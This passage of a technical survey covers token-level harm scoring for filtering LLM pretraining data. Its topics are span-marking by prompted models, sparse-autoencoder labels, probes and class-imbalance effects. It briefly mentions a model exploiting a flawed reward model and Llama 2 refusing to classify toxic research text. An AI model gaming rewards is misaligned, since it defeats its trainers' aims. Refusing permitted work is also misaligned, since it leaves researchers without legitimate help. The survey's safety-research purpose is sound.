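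When token rewards must add up to a fixed total, a model can't get more reward just by adding tokens. In Chan and colleagues' method, a longer answer divides the same reward among more tokens. When each token's reward is the change in score from one prefix to the next, a model can't gain by making an answer worse and then better, because the changes cancel out. The total can still be wrong, and Chan and colleagues warn that a method that optimizes rewards faster might also exploit a flawed reward model faster. Their experiments showed no more exploitation than ordinary training did, though they didn't explore this fully.

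### Scoring text that already exists

A trainer who weights a corpus doesn't need to worry about this kind of gaming, because the model isn't writing the text and so can't lengthen a forum post to earn more reward.

Chan and colleagues' guarantee about optimal models also does not hold when attention shares are used as token weights. Reinforcement learning credits each token with its own reward and the rewards that come after it. In the tomato example, "complete" is credited with −1.0 − 0.6 = −1.6 under the prefix rule and with −1 under the edit rule, so training discourages it either way. A token weight, however, affects only its own token, so moving a penalty from "idiot" to "complete" changes what the language model learns.

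*TLCR*'s rewards are easier to convert into training weights than attention shares are, because a reward of zero means neutral. A trainer could use a weight of 1 for rewards of zero or more and 1 + rₜ for negative ones, which would give "stupid" in the earlier example a weight of 0.3. Attention shares have no neutral point, and using them would mark no token as harmful in a document with a positive reward.

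Li and colleagues combine the rewards with a judgment of the whole text. In a preferred answer, they keep the loss only on segments whose reward is above a baseline, and in a rejected answer only on segments at or below it. Applied to a corpus, the rule for preferred answers would keep a good document but mask its bad passages. The rule for rejected answers matters for unlikelihood loss, because it would avoid penalizing the harmless parts of a bad document.

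They also give the strongest warning against using token rewards this way. They argue that token rewards depend on the reward model and the language model having similar knowledge, and that even slight differences in style can change the scores drastically. They consider training on existing text with such rewards almost impossible. A web corpus contains far more styles than one model's answers do.

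Nikulkov's results on unfamiliar data are somewhat less discouraging. On Anthropic's preference data, the new reward model picked the better answer in 66% of pairs from the first half of each answer when it had trained on the same collection, and in 58% or 55% when it had trained on one of two others. Accuracy on complete answers fell by at least as much, from 73% to 63% or 57%, so token scores aren't especially sensitive to a change of data. But all of these texts are answers to prompts, and most web pages are not. A prefix score also estimates how texts like those in the training data usually continue. A model trained on chat answers might therefore penalize the words that introduce a quoted threat in a news report, as if much worse text followed than actually does.

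## Prompting large language models to mark harmful spans

A prompted large language model can mark harmful spans using a written description of what counts as harmful, whereas a reward model learns what to penalize from thousands of examples. The prompt contains the description, the text and a request to mark the harmful parts. No one has to collect marked posts, and switching from insults to instructions for making weapons, for example, only takes a new prompt.

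### From a prompt to token scores

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The prompt contains the guidelines that human annotators would get, followed by the text. The model replies in JSON with one entry for each span. Each entry gives a reason, then the quoted words and a category, so the model writes its explanation before it chooses the words. A program then searches the text for each quotation to find its character positions, and the trainer converts these into token labels.

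A search for the quoted span can find the wrong words. Suppose the text is "My stupid phone died again, and you're stupid for laughing." The model correctly quotes the second "stupid" as an insult. A program that takes the first match marks characters 3 to 8, which describe the phone, and the insult at characters 39 to 44 keeps its full weight. The prompt can prevent this by asking for an occurrence number (here 2) or a longer quotation such as "you're stupid", although the longer quotation also masks "you're".

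A quotation only shows whether each token is marked, whereas a tagger gives each token a probability. A trainer who wants soft weights could run the prompt several times and weight each token by the fraction of runs that mark it, much like the fraction of annotators who highlight a character. Five runs would take five times as much compute.

### Quotations, tags and positions

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways for a model to mark a span. The model can quote the span, copy the whole text with tags around the span, or give the span's start and end positions as numbers.

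Quotations and tags both depend on exact copying, and language models tend to correct typos, capital letters and spacing as they copy. In one example, the model quoted "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens", and the program found no match. The problem is probably worse for deliberately misspelled insults. If a post says "stuuupid" and the model quotes "stupid", the search fails and the insult stays in training. A program can accept near matches, but then it may pick the wrong words.

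A model that marks a span by its character positions doesn't have to copy the text, but it does have to count characters. Because it reads tokens and has no direct access to character numbers, its positions are informed guesses. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) asked four models for both the positions and the words of each span. For every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to different text from the words it had quoted. The researchers ignored the positions and searched for the quoted words instead.

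Semin and colleagues tested the methods on names, grammar errors, translation errors and an artificial task with many repeated words. The table gives character-level F1 scores for the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. A span counts only if its category is also correct.

| Method | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags in a copy of the text | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
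| Quotations | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Quotations with occurrence numbers | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
| Positions | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Positions, with numbers added to the text | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |

The researchers also tested open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and tags gave the most consistent results across the four tasks. But tags make the reply much longer. By the researchers' formulas, a reply that marks m spans averaging l characters in an n-character text takes about n + 28m characters with tags, 13 + m(29 + l) with quotations and 17m with positions. For the 1,000-character tomato comment, where "silly" is the only harmful word, that is 1,028 characters with tags, 47 with a quotation and 17 with positions.

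Most toxic spans are single words, so quotations with occurrence numbers are probably the best choice for a large corpus. Long documents repeat words more often, so a trainer could split them into short passages to make counting easier.

Semin and colleagues also wrote a program, LogitMatch, that keeps the model from altering the text it quotes. When the model starts a quotation, LogitMatch allows only tokens that occur in the text. After that, it allows only the next token of the text or the end of the quotation. LogitMatch raised the F1 of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 on grammar errors from 12.1 to 17.4 and made little difference on names. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with GPT-5-mini. It also can't tell which occurrence the model is quoting when a word appears twice in the text.

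### Toxic words in English

*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) compares prompted models with a trained tagger on the same toxic spans. Its data come from ToxicSpans, HateXplain, two other collections of offensive posts, and ToxiGen, which contains GPT-3-written statements about minority groups. Six students labelled 11,498 of these texts for toxicity and for the group they target. Only three of the students were still available to mark the toxic spans, which were the words that made a text toxic, or the whole sentence if no particular words did.

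Krippendorff's alpha for the spans was 0.55, well below 0.8, even though the students had gone through three rounds of training. This isn't directly comparable with the character-level kappa of 0.55 that Pavlopoulos and colleagues had reported for ToxicSpans, because the alpha calculation gives partial credit when one student's marked words include another's.

In 33% of the texts with marked spans, the span was the whole sentence. Token scores have no advantage over sentence scores for these texts, but the "whole sentence" label still marks the text as toxic, unlike an empty gold span in the SemEval data. The paper gives a median span length of one word, a mean of 1.91 and a maximum of 11, which must leave out the whole-sentence cases.

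The researchers prompted each model to copy the text with brackets around the toxic words, or to answer "all sentence". The table gives the results on the toxic texts in the test set. The researchers trained SpanBERT, the tagger, on the students' marks. The distilled models are versions of Llama trained to reason using the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
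| SpanBERT | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning first | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
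| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

(The 0.4 is probably a misprint, since that model's precision and recall imply 0.49.)

Models with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. The distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama found 87% of the toxic words, but more than half of what it marked was harmless. When instructed to reason first, GPT-4o got the same F1 with fewer false alarms and more misses. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama missed 78% of the toxic words, so a trainer who relied on it would leave those words at full weight.

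Most models, including SpanBERT, did much better on whole-sentence spans than on shorter ones, so the table probably overstates how well they find individual words. The table also leaves out harmless texts. In a separate test, GPT-4o classified texts as toxic or harmless with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.85, which imply that it wrongly called about a third of the harmless texts toxic. Many of those texts mention minority groups, so GPT-4o should mislabel ordinary web pages less often, but a corpus contains vastly more of them.

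### Finding the words is easier than judging the text

Results on Chinese text suggest that prompted models are better at locating toxic words than at deciding whether a text is toxic. *ToxiTrace* tested several prompted models on 2,533 Chinese texts with marked toxic spans. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a character-level F1 of 79.7, and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 had 74.7. Integrated gradients and LIME, applied to a trained classifier, scored 49.9 and 47.9. But on another collection, Qwen3 correctly labeled 74.0% of whole posts as toxic or not, compared with 82.7% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on that collection.

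A trainer could therefore use an ordinary classifier to choose the toxic documents and prompt a language model to mark the harmful words in those documents only. That would also save money. Gemini took about an hour and a half on the 2,533 texts. *ToxiTrace*'s own encoder took two minutes and scored 77.6, although Gemini had helped label its training data.

In 2024, Nirmal and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. GPT-3.5 classified posts poorly in their tests, with 58% to 66% accuracy on four of five datasets, so they asked it only to list the words that made a post hateful. They removed common words such as "the" and compared its lists with HateXplain's human rationales. On average, the shared words made up 99.2% of the shorter of the two lists but only 60.4% of all the words on either list, so one list was much longer than the other.

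The agreement with HateXplain has a drawback, because GPT-3.5 also marked the names of targeted groups. It listed "black" and "muslims" as derogatory language in a post that asked to see "the black muslims". In a comment that began with "Dirty" and an obscenity and then insulted Jews, it listed "israeli", "zionist", "jews" and the obscenity, but not "dirty". Better guidelines might prevent this. For example, TRuST's instructions to its students mark only "ignore" in the sentence "We need to ignore the needs of disabled people".

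A model may also refuse to process toxic text. *ToxiTrace* reports that Llama 2 7B couldn't complete the classification task because of its safety training. Treating a refusal as "no harmful spans" would give full training weight to texts toxic enough to trigger one. It is safer to send those texts to another model or leave them out.

### Evidence from errors, translations and propaganda

Most research on prompted span marking concerns other kinds of text. Kasner and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three tasks: finding mistakes in short summaries of weather, phone and football data, finding translation errors, and finding 18 propaganda techniques in news articles.

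The researchers first tried different prompts on 84 of the data summaries. The table gives two F1 scores, measured against their own marks, and the average number of spans each model marked per summary. Both F1 scores give credit for a span only if its category is right. The DeepSeek-R1 in the table is the 70-billion-parameter distilled version.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B: F1 | Llama 3.3 70B: spans per summary | DeepSeek-R1 70B: F1 | DeepSeek-R1 70B: spans per summary |
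|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, with a reason for each span | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Without the detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| With five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Without reasons | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Without detailed guidelines, both models marked more spans and agreed less with the researchers. The same would probably happen with harm, since "toxic" is at least as vague as "mistake". Step-by-step reasoning made Llama mark far fewer spans, because it left real errors unmarked whenever it found some argument against marking them. A model could miss insults in the same way if it looked for an innocent reading of every rude comment.

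On the data summaries, the best models agreed with crowd workers about as well as crowd workers agreed with each other. They did worse on propaganda. Kasner and colleagues measured agreement there with gamma, which resembles Krippendorff's alpha but first pairs up the spans that two annotators marked. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.16, while the dataset's expert annotators reached 0.31 among themselves.

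Low agreement with human marks didn't always mean that a model was wrong. The researchers judged 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and found 49.5% fully correct. Of 108 marks by crowd workers, they found 45.3% correct. Even the models' correct marks overlapped with the human ones on only 24% of characters, or 51% if the category didn't matter. The researchers judged each mark only once, but the result suggests that F1 against human marks can understate the quality of a model's marks.

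The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category, which makes no difference to a trainer who masks every category. It matters more that they often marked too much, such as stray web formatting, and that one model occasionally marked a passage while explaining that it was correct.

Marking 1,000 summaries cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini. The summaries average 118 words, so o3-mini costs about $30 per million words. Marking a trillion-word corpus at that rate would cost about $30 million, so a trainer would more likely use the model's marks to train a cheaper classifier.

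In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a stricter comparison. Two sets of people had marked errors in translations covering 14 language pairs. The researchers compared each set's annotations with the other's and with those of four models, and averaged the results. The F1 score for span overlap counts a span as found if it shares at least one character with the other annotator's span. The F1 score for character overlap also measures how much of the span they share.

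| Annotators compared | Span overlap | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Human and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Human and GPT-OSS-120B | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Human and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Human and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The models' scores fall much more than people's when the measure becomes stricter. The models often notice the same error as a person but mark a different span around it. This hardly matters to a moderator who only wants to know roughly where a problem is, but in training, the words marked by mistake lose their weight and the missed words keep theirs.

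The models also had trouble recognizing text without errors. Two people agreed on which translations were error-free with an F1 of 0.47, but the F1 between a person and DeepSeek-V3.1 was only 0.05, which suggests that the model marked errors in nearly every translation. Most text in a corpus is harmless, so a harm scorer that did the same would wrongly mark much of it as harmful.

Models didn't always follow clear guidelines. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the guidelines required a score of zero for translations into the wrong variety. People followed this rule, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. Similarly, a model told to ignore insults quoted in a news report might still mark them.

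These results probably understate how well models mark insults, which are short and often obvious, whereas finding translation errors requires comparing two texts. The researchers also switched off or limited reasoning in the three open models. The results are a better guide to harms that depend on what a whole passage claims.

### Manipulation and dangerous requests

Propaganda is one such harm. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected Arabic and English texts with spans marked for 23 propaganda techniques, such as appeals to fear. Individual annotators' marks agreed with the final labels at a gamma of about 0.54. On the Arabic test texts, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on the marks had an F1 of 0.421, compared with 0.117 for GPT-4 prompted without examples (a 2024 result).

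The tests of newer models covered only whether a text contained propaganda at all. On Arabic, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.646 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.505, compared with 0.763 for the trained Qwen model and 0.499 for guessing by coin toss. Newer models may be better at finding the exact words, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement when they are prompted without examples.

Requests for dangerous information are harder to mark because the words may be harmless individually. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) locates the decisive words with a guard model, which classifies requests as safe or unsafe. It masks one token at a time and ranks the tokens by how much the unsafe score falls, then rewrites the top-ranked tokens and checks how often the request becomes safe. This worked better than ranking tokens by attention, but like the erasure method for document classifiers, it finds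 the words that change the classifier's verdict. Masking only those words in a training document might still leave the rest of the instructions at full weight.

The prompt itself can also force a model to mark harmless words. *CANS* (2026), which steers a model by adjusting some of its neurons, used a prompted language model to mark a span in each response. The prompt fixed the label in advance and asked for a "meaningful contextual fragment" if no single expression was toxic. The model had to say which kind of span it had chosen, and the researchers warn that a contextual span isn't necessarily toxic. Contextual spans suit their purpose, but anyone reusing the marks for training would have to keep only the spans labelled as toxic cues.

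### Sensitivity to the prompt and the run

Examples in the prompt can help or hurt. In TRuST, the examples were training posts similar to the one the model was marking. One example was enough to improve both Llama models' spans, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed at least two. Almaghout and colleagues found that examples didn't improve models' agreement with people. In *ToolHACE* (2026), which tests whether models can find false statements in answers based on tool outputs, examples sharply lowered the span F1 of every prompted model.

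In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) found that adding examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on HateXplain's three labels from 0.50 with no examples to 0.29 with 16. The F1 with examples varied by about 0.10 across three random selections of examples. They measured labels, not spans, but if the examples change whether a model labels a post hateful, they will probably change which spans it marks too.

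Repeating the same prompt seems to change less. Semin and colleagues ran each open model five times and found an average standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 points of F1, depending on the task. But two runs can have the same F1 and mark different tokens. For example, each could find a different half of the insults in a corpus. A trainer should therefore also measure how often two runs mark the same tokens, because the language model learns from the individual marks.

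## Labelling a whole pretraining corpus token by token

Prompted models can mark harmful spans without any training data, but running them over a pretraining corpus would cost too much. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for a recent run of Marin, an open project that builds language models. The team started with 18.71 billion documents containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Marking the whole corpus would cost roughly $570 million at about $30 per million words, the rate for o3-mini in Kasner and colleagues' tests.

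Smaller models are slow too. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard 3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter safety classifier, labelled 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on one small graphics processor. At that rate per document, labelling Marin's documents would take about 174 years, and probably longer because they average 1,350 tokens, far more than a typical prompt.

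A scorer has to be much smaller than the language model to add little computation to training. Reading a token takes computation in proportion to the size of the model, and training on it takes about three times as much because it also requires a backward pass through the network. If a scorer with S parameters reads each token once and a language model with N parameters trains on it once, scoring takes about S/(3N) as much computation as training. For a 100-billion-parameter language model, a 70-billion-parameter scorer would add 23%, not counting any answers it writes, and a 450-million-parameter scorer would add 0.15%.

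To avoid running an expensive model on the whole corpus, developers run it on a sample and train a small classifier on its labels, a method called distillation. They can also avoid scoring the same text twice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over 1.15 trillion tokens in which many documents appeared several times. Within each part of the corpus, it scored a document once and copied the score to its duplicates.

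### One score for every token in a sentence

The early way to get token scores with little compute was to score whole sentences. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split 1.95 million documents into sentences, scored each one with Detoxify, a small toxicity classifier, and gave every token its sentence's score. Detoxify was trained on short online comments, so it was better suited to sentences than to long documents.

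One method multiplies each token's loss by exp(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β controls how strongly R affects the weight. With β = 0.5, tokens in a sentence with a 0.9 probability of being toxic get a weight of 0.17, and those in a sentence with a 0.01 probability get 0.98. A variant subtracts from R a learned prediction of the sentence's reward at each token, so weights can differ within a sentence. They are lowest where the reward falls furthest below the prediction.

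In the method that worked best, Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, trained on everything without weighting the loss, and then prompted the model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use a similar marker for sentences with hazardous knowledge. They argue that hazardous and harmless expertise share vocabulary and concepts, so suppressing one tends to damage the other.

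Detoxify is about as large as the 124-million-parameter language models in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, so by the formula above, scoring took about a third as much computation as training. That share would be much smaller for a modern language model, but the scores would still cover whole sentences rather than individual tokens.

### Labelling a sample with sparse autoencoders

Rathi and Radford built a scorer for individual tokens. They filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, and excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

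Nobody had marked medical tokens for them, so they took labels from inside another language model. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers x. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild x from a large set of features, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers for feature i, fᵢ is the feature's activation on this token, and b is a constant. Almost all the activations are zero for any one token, which makes many features easy to describe. For example, a feature may be active only on names of drugs.

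Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided from the description whether the feature was medical. They also scored how well each description fitted its feature and discarded those that scored below 0.9. This left 600 medical features, ranging from general ones such as "references to health and medical information" to one about research on a single drug.

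The program labels a token medical if at least two of these features have activations on it at least four standard deviations above their averages. Requiring two features guards against errors from poor feature descriptions and from general health features that also respond to biochemistry. The program then labels a token next to a medical token as medical if at least one of the features has any positive activation on it, and repeats this step until no labels change.

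Suppose that in the sentence "Then insert the catheter slowly," two medical features are strongly active on "catheter", and one is faintly active on "insert" and on "the". "Catheter" gets the medical label at once, "the" gets it in the next round because it is beside "catheter", and "insert" gets it in the round after that. If no medical feature is active on "Then", the spreading stops there. Rathi and Radford wanted to label whole phrases like this one, not only keywords. A weakness of the rule is that "insert" would have stayed non-medical if no medical feature had been active on "the".

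They chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that some noise remains. They then moved the labels from Gemma's tokens to their own models' tokens with the any-overlap rule described earlier.

### A small classifier that reads in both directions

Rathi and Radford labelled only 128,000 documents with Gemma, because running it over the whole corpus would have taken more computation than training their largest language model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. About three quarters of the documents were academic papers and the rest were educational web pages. They sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from these documents to train a classifier.

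The classifier combines two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left. For each token, the program joins their two lists of numbers into one list h and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the probability that the token is medical. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the two language models alone. This is a linear probe. Rathi and Radford preferred it to training the whole network because a larger network could more easily learn the mistakes in the labels.

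The table gives F1 scores for the classifiers they tried. Validation tokens come from the same mix as the training data, while test tokens come only from web pages.

| Classifier | Parameters, in millions | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general encoder | 395 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on educational web pages | 65 | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair of language models, trained on the same pages | 122 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
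| Pair of the same size, with half the training text from medical papers | 122 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 226 | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final pair | 448 | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The largest gain came from replacing the encoder, which learns by filling in hidden words, with the pair of language models. Extra medical papers helped slightly on the validation tokens but not at all on web pages, the text that has to be filtered. Rathi and Radford conclude that small specialised models beat large general ones. The 122-million-parameter pair supports this, since it has less than a third of ModernBERT-large's parameters, but the final pair is slightly larger than ModernBERT-large.

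By the formula above, the final pair would add about 8% to the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and much less for larger models. When the team set each classifier's threshold to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, the more accurate classifiers generally made better filters.

All these scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, not with human judgments. The labels contain errors, so a classifier that scored 1 would have learned the errors too.

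For comparison, Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier on the same pair of language models, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its test F1 was higher, at 0.941, but classifying whole documents is an easier task. It classified 18% of documents as medical, and the autoencoder labelled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. The token classifier labelled more than a tenth of the tokens as medical in 37% of documents, so at least 19% of all documents have that much medical text and still pass the document filter.

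### Training on coarse labels

Autoencoder features may not exist for every kind of harm, so Rathi and Radford tested whether they needed token labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or single sentences as medical or not, and each token took the label of its document or sentence. They trained probes on these labels and tested them on the autoencoder's token labels. The probes were only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Language models trained on text filtered with these probes also came close to the original result, although the gap grew with model size.

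A probe can be more precise than its labels because it has to give similar tokens similar scores. Suppose each token is labelled by whether its document is medical. If "catheter" appears 100 times in the sample, 95 of them in medical documents, the score that best fits its labels is 0.95. If "however" appears equally often in medical and non-medical documents, its best score is 0.5. A threshold between the two scores separates the words, even though every token in a document had the same label. The separation isn't perfect, because the language models' representation of "however" also reflects the topic of the surrounding text.

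### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In another experiment, Rathi and Radford used a weak classifier to produce the labels. They trained a probe on a pair of 13-million-parameter language models and used it to label the half of the training set it hadn't seen. They then trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter models with these labels. The second probe was more accurate than the first at the token level but consistently less accurate at the document level.

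The number of examples probably explains much of the difference. Half of the training set contains about four million tokens but only 64,000 documents. The strong probe has about 1,800 weights to learn, seven times as many as the weak one. Training on tokens gives it more than 2,000 examples per weight, so the weak probe's random mistakes largely cancel out, while training on documents gives it only about 36, which leaves it more room to fit those mistakes. Tokens from the same document are not independent examples, so the real difference in examples per weight is smaller than these ratios suggest.

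A weak classifier's mistakes may also be more systematic on documents than on tokens. If it always labels articles about hospital management as medical, the strong probe has no contrary examples to learn from. But many words in those articles, such as "budget", also appear in plainly non-medical text, and when the probe is trained on tokens, those occurrences lower its score for them.

Rathi and Radford also found that aggressive thresholds can partly make up for poor labels. They point out, however, that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and that a developer training the world's most capable model would have no better model to do the labelling.

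### From a topic to a way of using words

Toxicity depends much more on how someone uses words than a topic like medicine does. A feature that responds to "idiot" may also respond to the title of Dostoevsky's novel, or to a court report that quotes an insult. Requiring two active features doesn't help if both respond to the word itself. Some hostile comments would get no labels. The complaint about "all these Portlanders moving to California" uses only ordinary words, so probably no token would score far enough above average on any insult feature for the spreading to start.

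Coarse labels would also work less well for toxicity than for medical text. In Rathi and Radford's medical documents, about half the tokens are medical, so copying the document's label to every token is right about half the time. In the SemEval posts, gold spans cover only 13% of the average toxic comment. Averaging over many documents would still raise the scores of common insults, but it would also raise the scores of group names, which can also happen when comparing two language models.

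A version for toxicity would therefore need training examples that use the same words both as insults and harmlessly, and features or labels that distinguish the two. Rathi and Radford's probe could use such examples, since it reads the context on both sides of each token, but they didn't try this. They also note that a model trained without medical text has hardly seen medical terms, while a model trained without toxic text has still seen most of the words used in toxic text in other contexts.

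Influence methods estimate how much training on a token changes what the model later does, so they don't need to classify the token's topic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies this to toxicity by flagging the tokens with the top 1% of influence scores, giving priority to documents that seem most relevant to toxicity. It also includes a window of tokens around each flagged one, because toxicity rarely lies in one token. The threshold is relative, so it would flag 1% of tokens even in a corpus with no toxic text, and the window adds harmless tokens. *Bergson* (2026) computes influence scores for knowledge about biological weapons. Its developers check the scores by retraining one model without the top 10% of tokens and another without a random 10%, then comparing the two. Unlike an F1 score, this comparison tests how removing high-scoring tokens affects the trained model, which is what a trainer cares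 about.

### Balanced samples and natural text

Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on equal numbers of medical and non-medical tokens, but no real corpus has such a balance. An F1 measured on an even sample can be a very misleading guide to performance on natural text. A classifier with a precision and recall of 0.894 on an even sample wrongly flags 10.6% of harmless tokens. The table shows how this classifier performs, with its threshold unchanged, as the target becomes rarer.

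| Share of tokens in the target class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Medicine is common in educational web pages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt the token classifier to require three active features instead of two, and it flagged 9.2% of tokens at its best threshold. Toxic text is much rarer. In the Hindi web corpus described in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), documents with high toxicity scores contain 1.7% of the tokens. If only 13% of the text in those documents were toxic, as in the SemEval posts, toxic text would make up about 0.2% of the corpus. Estimates depend on the corpus and the unit counted. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) counts 3.39% of sentences as toxic or hateful in a small corpus for language-learning experiments.

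A trainer can raise the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more. Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier shows this trade-off on randomly sampled web pages. It ranked documents very well, with an AUC of 0.98, but its best F1 was 0.78. When it removed 99% of the medical documents, its precision was 0.45, so more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. At a precision of 0.94, it caught only 51% of the medical ones. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.941, but the two teams used different models, labels and test documents, so the balance of the sample may explain only part of the gap.

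Glarou and Jaggi went beyond masking by training small models to give medical text a lower probability, and then measured how much medical text it took to undo this. The training was harder to undo when it targeted whole documents than when it targeted only the tokens that the token classifier had flagged. They suspect that this is partly because of errors in the token labels. Targeting only the flagged tokens did less damage to the models' performance on biology, though.

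Tests on artificial documents can mislead in the same way. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several document classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One compared two language models like those described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The team used the smaller model to scan the corpus because Sonnet was too expensive.

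They also tried a filter that combined the two. The language model trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter, although the combined filter should have been at least as good as the small model alone. Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy on these questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the test documents, which language models had written.

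*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited its classifier, which rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and found many false alarms on real text. When the team rated flagged documents again, 85% of those originally rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4 got a lower score. Some of these may still be mildly harmful, but training weights based on the original scores would have penalized most of them too heavily.

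A better test for a corpus scorer would sample tokens at random from the corpus, add extra high-scoring tokens so that there are enough harmful ones to count, and reweight the results to match the corpus's proportions. People would have to label these samples, which is affordable because a few thousand documents are enough to estimate precision.

### What developers report about their own filters

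Developers publish little about how they filter pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trained its own models on filtered data, says that some companies mention filtering but none describe their methods. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model does mention filtering harmful content before pretraining, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. The experiment by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, which Anthropic published five days after the Fortune article, scores documents, not tokens.

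More recent reports mention filtering within documents mainly for personal data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove or redact sexual content and personal information, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future versions.

Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026), which also detects personal data, is the closest a large laboratory has come to a public token scorer. It started as an ordinary left-to-right language model. OpenAI replaced its output layer with one that gives each token a label, such as the beginning or end of a span, let each token draw on nearby words on both sides, and trained the model on marked examples. The finished model labels all the tokens of a text in one run. The same method could produce a harm scorer if the training examples marked harmful spans instead of personal data, and it would need one model where Rathi and Radford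 used two.

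## Toxicity classifiers that disagree and change over time

Many per-token scores begin as the output of a classifier that scores a whole sentence or document. Korbak and colleagues gave every token the Detoxify score of its sentence. Wu and colleagues turned changes in Perspective's score into sentence rewards, and attribution methods divide a document classifier's output among the tokens. These scores inherit the classifier's errors and depend on which classifier the trainer chose. If the classifier's owner updates it, they also depend on when the trainer ran it.

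### Where the common classifiers come from

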